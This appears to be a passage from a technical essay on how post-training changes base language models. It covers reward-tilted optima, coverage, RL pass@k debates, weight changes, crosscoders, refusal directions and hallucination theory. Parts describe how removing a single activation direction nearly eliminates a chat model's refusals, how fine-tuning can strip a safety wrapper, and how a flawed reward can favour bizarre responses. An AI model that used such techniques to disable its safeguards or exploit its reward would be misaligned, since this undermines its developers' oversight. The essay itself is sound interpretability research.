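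The exponential can also make very rare responses likely. Suppose a flawed reward model gives ordinary responses a reward of 1 and one bizarre response a reward of 4. If the bizarre response has a base probability of one in a million, then with $\beta = 0.2$ its probability rises to 77%, so an explanation that left it out would be badly wrong about the assistant.

### When the formula fails

Developers often use a tiny penalty or none. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on an unusually long training run, used $\beta = 0.0001$ and noted that other recent work had argued for dropping the penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal model under such a small penalty gives practically all the probability to correct responses, in the same proportions as in the base model. With no penalty, every model that always answers correctly is optimal, so the base model and the reward no longer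 determine which one training produces.

Long training can also change what the penalty refers to. The NVIDIA team repeatedly replaced the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model they were training. If every stage reached its optimum under the same reward, the result after $m$ stages would be

$$p_m(y\mid x) \propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{m\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is what a single stage would produce with the penalty divided by $m$. The base model would still be part of the formula, but with less and less influence. The team also changed the tasks and the reward between stages, so an explanation of the final model would need a record of each stage.

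Real training does not usually reach the optimum. The training program can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it might sample only eight for each prompt. If the base model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, all eight responses will be wrong in 92% of cases.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it does not cover prompts that were absent from training. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to refuse other harmful requests may well change how it responds to the email request. The base model's probabilities and the reward are not enough to calculate the size of that change.

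### Coverage

Even where the formula fails, reinforcement learning depends on the model producing a good response now and then. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this requirement. Coverage is how much probability a base model gives to good responses, and so how many samples we need to find one. They measure failures of coverage with

$$\mathrm{Cov}_k = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim p_D}\!\left[\frac{p_D(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} \ge k\right],$$

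where $p_D$ is the distribution of responses in the training data. This is the share of those responses whose probability under the model is too low by a factor of $k$ or more, so a smaller value is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues consider a simple way to use a model, which is to draw about $k$ responses and keep the best. They prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_k$ determines, up to constant factors, how much reward this method loses compared with a good reference model. (For this result, the reference model takes the place of $p_D$ in the definition.)

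Two models can have the same loss but very different coverage. Suppose each prompt has exactly one good response. Model A gives it a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 1 in 148, on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on 95% of prompts and $e^{-100}$ on the rest. Both models have an average loss of 5 nats per response. With 10 attempts per prompt, model A finds the good response on 7% of prompts and model B on 95%. With 1,000 attempts, model A succeeds on 99.9% of prompts, but model B still succeeds on only 95%.

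Chen, Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained models to reason about graphs. As training continued, the models' divergence from the data kept falling, but their coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success over many attempts better than divergence did.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage, but the guarantee is extremely weak for long responses. If $D$ is the model's divergence from the data over a whole response, then

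$$\mathrm{Cov}_k \le \frac{D}{\ln k - 1}.$$

The corrected Chinchilla formula put that model's error at about 0.16 nats per token. At that rate, $D$ is 160 nats for a 1,000-token response, and we would need about $10^{695}$ samples to guarantee that $\mathrm{Cov}_k$ is at most 10%.

Real models do much better than this. Chen, Huang and colleagues' explanation is that coverage generalises faster than loss. Suppose a response appears once in 10,000 examples and is missing from a training set of 1,000. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives this response zero probability, so its expected loss on new examples is infinite. But it fails to cover the response in only about one new example in 10,000.

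The logarithm in the loss also helps. If a model gives a training example less than $1/k$ of its true probability, this costs at least $\ln k$ nats compared with the true distribution. Suppose this happens for a share $c$ of $n$ examples. The model can still have the lowest training loss only if it makes up the total cost, $c\,n\ln k$, by overfitting the other examples. If overfitting can gain at most $C$ nats, then

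$$c \le \frac{C}{n \ln k}.$$

The full theorem adds a term for responses missing from the training data, and it does not explicitly depend on response length. In the graph experiments, final divergence grew in proportion to length, but final coverage did not change with length.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution, and it describes the best fit to the data rather than what ordinary training produces. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs. Still, their results suggest that predicting how well post-training will work would require explaining the probabilities of whole responses, including unlikely ones.

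### Equal loss, different results

Two models that make the same predictions can still differ after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using transformers that predicted hidden tokens in the middle of artificial sentences. The researchers had written the process that generated the sentences, so they knew the lowest possible loss.

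One network was trained normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it harder to adapt to later tasks. A simple classifier was then trained on each network's activations to recover parts of the sentences' grammatical structure. For comparison, another classifier was trained on the exact probabilities of the hidden tokens, which is equivalent to using a perfect lookup table.

| Source of the activations | Pre-training loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
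|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hinder adaptation | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Perfect lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest loss but the worst results. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and some networks kept improving on the later tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

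The experiment did not use next-token models, and real text is too complicated for current models to reach the lowest possible loss. But it does show a limit of any account based only on a model's probabilities. Two base models with identical probabilities have the same coverage and the same tilted optimum, yet the same brief post-training could change them differently.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

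Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. For mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

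A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions fairly high probabilities, but the researchers tested this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' abilities remained within the limits of the base models.

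In a separate run, success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts. The tilted formula cannot account for this. With rewards of 0 and 1, it increases the chance of success on every training problem that the base model can ever solve, so the success rate should rise for any number of attempts. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model left the score with one attempt about the same and made the score with 128 attempts much lower.

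One reply is that these training runs were too short. NVIDIA's run took about 16,000 processor-hours and used 136,000 tasks from five areas. The team reports average improvements of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but did not compare the models over many attempts, so we cannot tell whether the training added abilities. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the requested answer format. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not a base model.

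Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, falls. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass through the data. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the average score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

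If one of the eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that further training on such a problem can hardly raise pass@256 but can make the model's responses less varied. Their argument is somewhat overstated, because a single success can be lucky. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, but only a 72% chance in 256 attempts.

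They also tracked the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers then designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares it with an ordinary method.

| Benchmark | Base model, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Ordinary method, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
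|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

These results show that reinforcement learning need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that it extends that range. On three of the benchmarks, the new method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts, and on AIME 2025 it solved three more of the 30 problems. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as newly solvable.

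*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. For these problems, training may settle on a wrong approach before a correct attempt appears. For example, if the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will usually all fail, but 256 attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time.

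The distinction between new and existing abilities may also depend on what we count as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can make previously unreachable solutions reachable by improving abilities the model already has. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, about 8% of attempts will succeed. The complete solution is new in practice, although the model could already do each step most of the time.

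Studies of networks' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 reasoning features that emerged during training, while *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports improvements without a change in how the model represents arithmetic errors. The many-attempt tests also used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they don't show what the largest training runs can add.

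### What would this mean for an explanation of the base model?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing responses more or less frequent, a complete explanation of the base model already covers the mechanisms the assistant uses. Researchers would mainly have to add a description of the reward and the training run. The details of the run matter because the base model and the reward do not determine which correct responses become rarer.

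If training makes existing steps more reliable, the explanation should still include the mechanism behind each step, but small errors in the estimates of each step's success rate will compound. In the 50-step example, estimating that rate at 97% instead of 95% would raise the predicted share of successful attempts from 8% to 22%.

If training builds new mechanisms, researchers will have to extend the explanation as those mechanisms form. ARC's plan allows for this, but reusing an explanation of the base model would save less work as post-training added more mechanisms. The same problem arises when developers train a model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way outperformed its base model with both few and many attempts. They attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from the stronger model, and an explanation of the base model would not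 include those patterns.

Refusing to help with a break-in is probably an easier case than solving a hard mathematics problem. People often decline improper requests in ordinary text, so a base model is likely to give refusals enough probability for post-training to reinforce them. It is harder to predict which new requests the assistant will refuse, because this depends on how training on other prompts changes the network.

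## Do the base model's mechanisms survive post-training?

Researchers compare the internals of a base model with those of an assistant made from it to find out whether post-training keeps or replaces the base model's mechanisms.

Early studies suggested that the mechanisms survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how a model keeps track of the properties of things mentioned earlier in a text. Models fine-tuned on arithmetic did this much better than their base model, but they used the same circuit, with more precise information about position. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them look different, and a few steps of further training can bring a hidden capability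 back. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while training it for an unrelated task.

Both studies looked at particular tasks, and neither tested long reinforcement learning, which has more opportunity to build something new.

### How many weights change?

The simplest way to compare a model before and after post-training is to subtract one set of weights from the other. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after training with reinforcement learning or preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model for about 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights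 unchanged.

The changed weights were spread through the network, with a similar share in almost every weight matrix. The changes to each matrix were nearly full rank, so they cannot be summarised as changes along a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. All the final weights were within 0.0001 of their values in the original runs, and the new models scored at least as well on the tests. The frozen weights therefore did not need to change, although the researchers could only identify them after a full training run.

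Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights mainly because the model usually learns from responses it wrote itself, which it already gives a fairly high probability. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference to the number of weights that changed.

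Rounding also partly explains why many stored weights stay the same. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, so if each training step moves the weight by 0.000003, the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training produces small adjustments to nearly all the weights, but rounding hides most of them. It cites a finding that this pattern of unchanged weights disappears when training is done entirely in a more precise 32-bit format.

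The number of changed weights also depends on how small a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, which can miss real changes, because the next value bfloat16 can store after 0.001 is less than 0.00001 away. *The Path Not Taken* allows for this and reports that reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The gap is still large, but reinforcement learning may change more than half the weights of some models.

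### Does a small change in weights mean a small change to the explanation?

It is tempting to conclude that if 80% of the weights are the same, 80% of the explanation must still apply. But a list of the changed weights is long even when most weights stay the same. Suppose that reinforcement learning changes 20% of the weights in a network with 32 billion of them. Recording which weights changed takes about

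$$32 \times 10^9 \times \big(-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8\big) \approx 23 \text{ billion bits,}$$

and recording whether each one rose or fell takes another 6.4 billion. The total is about 6% of the bits in the whole network. As with fine-tuning, describing the training data instead could take far fewer bits.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a base model computes a signal $h$ that is 1 for requests to break into an account and 0 for ordinary requests. It starts writing a refusal whenever $wh$ is greater than 0.5, where $w$ is a single weight. If $w$ is 0.4, the model never refuses. If post-training raises $w$ to 0.6, the model refuses every break-in request, although the mechanisms that compute the signal and write the refusal have not changed.

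In this example, the explanation of the base model might need only a very short addition if it already described $h$ accurately. But an explanation of the low loss might have left out $h$, just as it might have left out the rarely used mechanism for imitating a cautious professional. Researchers would then have to analyse an old mechanism that post-training had not altered. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much remains to be explained.

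### Which features are new?

Researchers can also compare what the two networks represent. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, describing the activations of both with one shared list of features. For a given text, each feature has a single activity level but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

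In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and its chat version. The standard method found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were artifacts of the method.

One cause is the penalty that the standard method places on the length of each direction. Suppose a feature has a true strength of $a$ in one model, and the crosscoder chooses a length $d$ to minimise the squared error plus the penalty:

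$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d, \qquad \text{which gives } d = \max\!\left(0,\; a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a feature with a strength of 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.7. If the same feature has a strength of 0.3 in the base model, it gets a length of zero there, so it looks new even though it has only become stronger. The other cause is that the crosscoder may represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the base model.

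To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took the chat model's direction for each feature and calculated how much of it they had to add to best match each model's activations. Dividing the base model's amount by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared feature. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.3. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising length, and most of its apparently new features passed the test.

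To measure how much these features matter, they took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added features from the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap between the predictions made from the base model's activations alone and the chat model's own predictions. For the first few tokens of a reply, where the two models differ most, it closed 78%. About 1,600 of the most chat-specific features closed 50% of the gap at the start of a reply, while a similar number of less specific ones closed only 6%.

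Part of the new behaviour therefore depends on a fairly small set of features. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. But these figures understate the total change, because the experiment used the chat model's later layers, which had also been through post-training. Over full replies, the information the crosscoder missed was at least as important as the information it captured. The method also cannot distinguish a concept learned during post-training from an old one that now responds to different text.

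### Knowledge, truth and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared particular mechanisms in base and post-trained models instead of looking for every difference. Their main experiments used the base model Llama-3.1-8B, its official chat version and a version other developers fine-tuned on example conversations.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one position and layer with those from a true statement about Paris. If the model then became more likely to call the statement true, that location held relevant information. The maps of important locations were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

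Du and colleagues also copied activations between the models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. The post-trained models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. An explanation of where the base model stores facts would therefore largely still apply after post-training, though additions would be needed to explain how the facts are represented.

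The model's internal representation of truth changed even less. The researchers found a direction associated with truth by subtracting a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the chat model's activations about as accurately as the chat model's own direction did, ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers about as effectively as using the chat model's own.

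These results are further evidence that the number of changed weights is a poor way to judge whether an explanation still holds after post-training. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes the great majority of weights, but the fine-tuned version of Llama kept nearly the same truth direction and stored facts in the same locations.

Post-trained models differ from base models in confidence, and this difference is still unexplained. Entropy neurons make a model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. Du and colleagues found that base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, and concluded that these neurons do not account for the difference. This is an important gap for an explanation that starts from next-token loss, because the loss depends directly on confidence.

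### Steering a base model to reason

If post-training mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, we might be able to get the same behaviour from the base model by activating those mechanisms at the right moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights:

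1. They trained a very small autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to continue as the reasoning model had.
3. The base model then wrote a solution. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

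For the four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model, although it affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the category at random in two of these pairs, steering closed between 20% and 28% of the gap, down from about 77%.

For four models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while training on another model's solutions adds or changes mechanisms. They acknowledge that their method for finding vectors may work less well for the four fine-tuned models.

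The average for reinforcement learning also combines very different results for small and large models. On the two harder sets of mathematics problems, steering closed about 93% of the gap for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but only 52% for those with 7 and 32 billion. The rest of the gap may be due to new mechanisms or to the limits of a method that uses so few vectors.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried an even simpler intervention in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a base model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement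 from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

Changing a few tokens can affect everything that follows. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did in the mixed solutions, produced 35% of the improvement. Where the two models' predictions differed, using the base model's most probable token helped much less than using the trained model's, so the benefit did not come only from making the base model less random.

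Neither experiment explains how the trained model selects the tokens where it intervenes. In both, the trained model runs alongside the base model and uses all its weights to make that selection. The computation involved could be large, even though the trained model may affect only 4% of the tokens. If reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses its mechanisms, researchers need to explain this computation as well as the base model.

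Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning does more than this. *Select and Improve* (2026) found in a controlled setting that reinforcement learning taught a model to choose between strategies it had already learned and also improved those strategies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that emerge during post-training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) added a component extracted from a trained model to its base model, but this achieved only a small fraction of the improvement from training.

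Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, tried to describe the new computation directly. They studied a model with 7 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. In each layer, they kept the base model's feed-forward part and trained a separate set of features to supply the difference:

$$\text{new feed-forward output} \approx \text{base feed-forward output} + \text{output of the added features}.$$

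The additions had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. With an average of only about three active per token across the whole network, the combined model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 13.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the added features. The combined models typically achieved 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning.

About 5,600 of the features were responsible for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them shortened responses by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on three of the four tests. Only about 8% of all the features seemed directly related to reasoning. Many more were active on technical subjects or ordinary language, so the fine-tuning may have added knowledge as well as a style of reasoning.

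Of these studies, this is probably the closest to an explanation of a base model plus an addition. But Hu and colleagues used the base model's feed-forward parts without explaining them. They also took the attention mechanism from the fine-tuned model, so their features do not cover the changes to attention.

### What must we add to explain a refusal?

Du and colleagues' results for refusal differ from their results for truth. They compared each model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations should make the model refuse less often, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often each version of Llama refused.

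| Requests and intervention | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

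The base model already has some of the mechanisms for refusing. It refuses about a fifth of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction makes it refuse most harmless ones. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work that made a base model refuse by adding a chat model's refusal direction. So a good explanation of the base model should include a mechanism for writing refusals and at least one signal that can activate it.

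However, a different signal controls refusals in the official chat version. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model lowers the refusal rate only from 98% to 95%, while removing the chat model's own direction lowers it to 1%. Post-training has therefore changed the part of the mechanism that is most needed to predict refusals.

The fine-tuned version is harder to interpret. It still responds strongly when researchers add the base model's refusal direction, but removing that direction makes no difference. Even when they remove the fine-tuned version's own refusal direction, it refuses 79% of harmful requests, so it probably has several ways to trigger a refusal. The percentages are approximate because Du and colleagues used 100 requests of each kind and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

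The new direction takes little space to write down. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each position in the residual stream, so a direction takes about 66,000 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with about 128 billion for the whole network. But to predict which requests will activate the direction, we also need to know how the earlier layers compute the signal.

Suppose the base model recognises 90% of break-in requests as harmful, whatever their wording, and refuses 20% of those it recognises. It then refuses 18% of all such requests. Post-training could produce a high refusal rate in at least two ways:

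- It could strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing, so that the model refuses 99% of the requests it recognises. The overall rate would be 89%, and researchers would only need to add the new strength of the connection to their explanation.
- It could connect refusal to a cruder signal, such as the word "hack". If only 60% of users' break-in requests contain that word, the model would refuse about 59% of them. Researchers would have to explain the new signal as well.

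To tell these apart, researchers would have to trace the signal back through the network or test harmful requests that do not contain the word.

The mechanism may have more parts than this. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a model's representation of harm from the signal that makes it refuse. Minder and colleagues found several features related to refusal in the chat version of Gemma, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues that refusal also depends on the character the model is playing. An explanation of the email refusal would need to identify which of these signals a break-in request activates and how they combine.

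It would also need to include the mechanisms for complying, because post-training does not necessarily remove them. Changing a single direction in its activations almost completely stopped Llama's chat version from refusing. The mechanisms for refusing can likewise survive training that makes a model comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a model fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. Adding a direction found in its activations still made it refuse harmless requests at a high rate.

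## Have general accounts of pre-training predicted particular behaviours?

To predict the email refusal from a network's internals, researchers would have to trace signals that nobody has yet traced. They could instead derive a behaviour of the finished assistant from the fact that developers trained the model to predict text. Researchers have tried this for invented facts, mistakes on simple puzzles, and harmful behaviour that spreads from one task to others. These accounts fall short of ARC's standard because they don't deduce a number from a network's weights. But each needs little information beyond a general account of pre-training to describe a particular behaviour.

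### Why a good predictor invents facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model that predicts text well will produce some plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors. In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

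They compare writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose that all plausible statements fall into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. A judge receives a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it errors picked evenly from $E$, and has to sort them. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}$ is how often the model writes errors and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is how often it misjudges a statement, then

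$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes statements that it would accept and how often the training text contains them. We can derive the bound in four steps:

1. The judge can accept an error or reject a valid statement. Each half of the mixture counts equally, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is the share of $E$ that the judge accepts plus the share of the training text that it rejects.
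2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore writes accepted errors at least as often as the share of $E$ that it accepts.
3. The model writes rejected statements as often as the training text contains them, to within $\delta$. The valid ones have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ altogether, so the rest must be errors.
4. Adding the errors from the second and third steps gives the bound.

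Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model, when used as a judge, rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half the mixture, and $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

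The argument depends on $\delta$ being small, which follows from low next-token loss. Suppose the probabilities of all the accepted statements are multiplied by a number $s$, and then all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the rate at which the loss changes with $s$ has size exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, a slightly different $s$ would reduce the loss, so a well-trained network that can make this adjustment should already have made it. A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly, because writers often state people's birthdays.

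For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound becomes a statement about the training text. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, there must be many others that the model has never seen. The model may well remember the ones that it saw once, but it has to guess the others. With $N$ training examples, of which a share $\mathrm{sr}$ state a fact that no other example states, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

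$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second and third terms are then 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time, less $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a model with $\delta = 0$ that errs at most 20.1% of the time in this case. One statistic of the text therefore almost fixes the error rate that we should expect.

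The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording and that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. Users will see more errors if they ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them.

This theory explained hallucination after it was already a notorious problem. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the bound, mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing cases that a model had made up. The theory added a testable quantitative link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data.

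### Why the errors can survive post-training

The bound is weak for a model with a large $\delta$, and post-training can make $\delta$ large. GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards. Developers could in principle train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess, so hallucinations are not inevitable in an assistant.

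To explain why assistants still hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues had to add a fact about how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random birthday, with one chance in 365, is a better answer than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points and a guess earns

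$$p - 9(1-p)$$

points on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9.

The reasoning about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish that grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. Developers can train a model with rewards that differ from the grading on the benchmarks they use to advertise it, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training has reduced some kinds of false statement, such as conspiracy theories. They also cite another possible cause, fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it, which can make its hallucination rate fall at first and then rise. Someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading schemes to measure how much the grading matters.

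The theory also cannot predict which wrong date a model will give. It is even less useful for errors that don't come from rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3", though the answer can be worked out from the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The general bound covers this case, because a model that can't count letters is also bad at classifying statements about letter counts as true or false, but we would have to test the model to find out that it can't count letters.

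### Accuracy depends on how probable the answer is

Kalai and colleagues' theory is about questions whose answers the model doesn't know. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) looks at tasks in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. One is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model trained on next-token prediction would do better when the decoded message was a likely piece of English.

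They derived this from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

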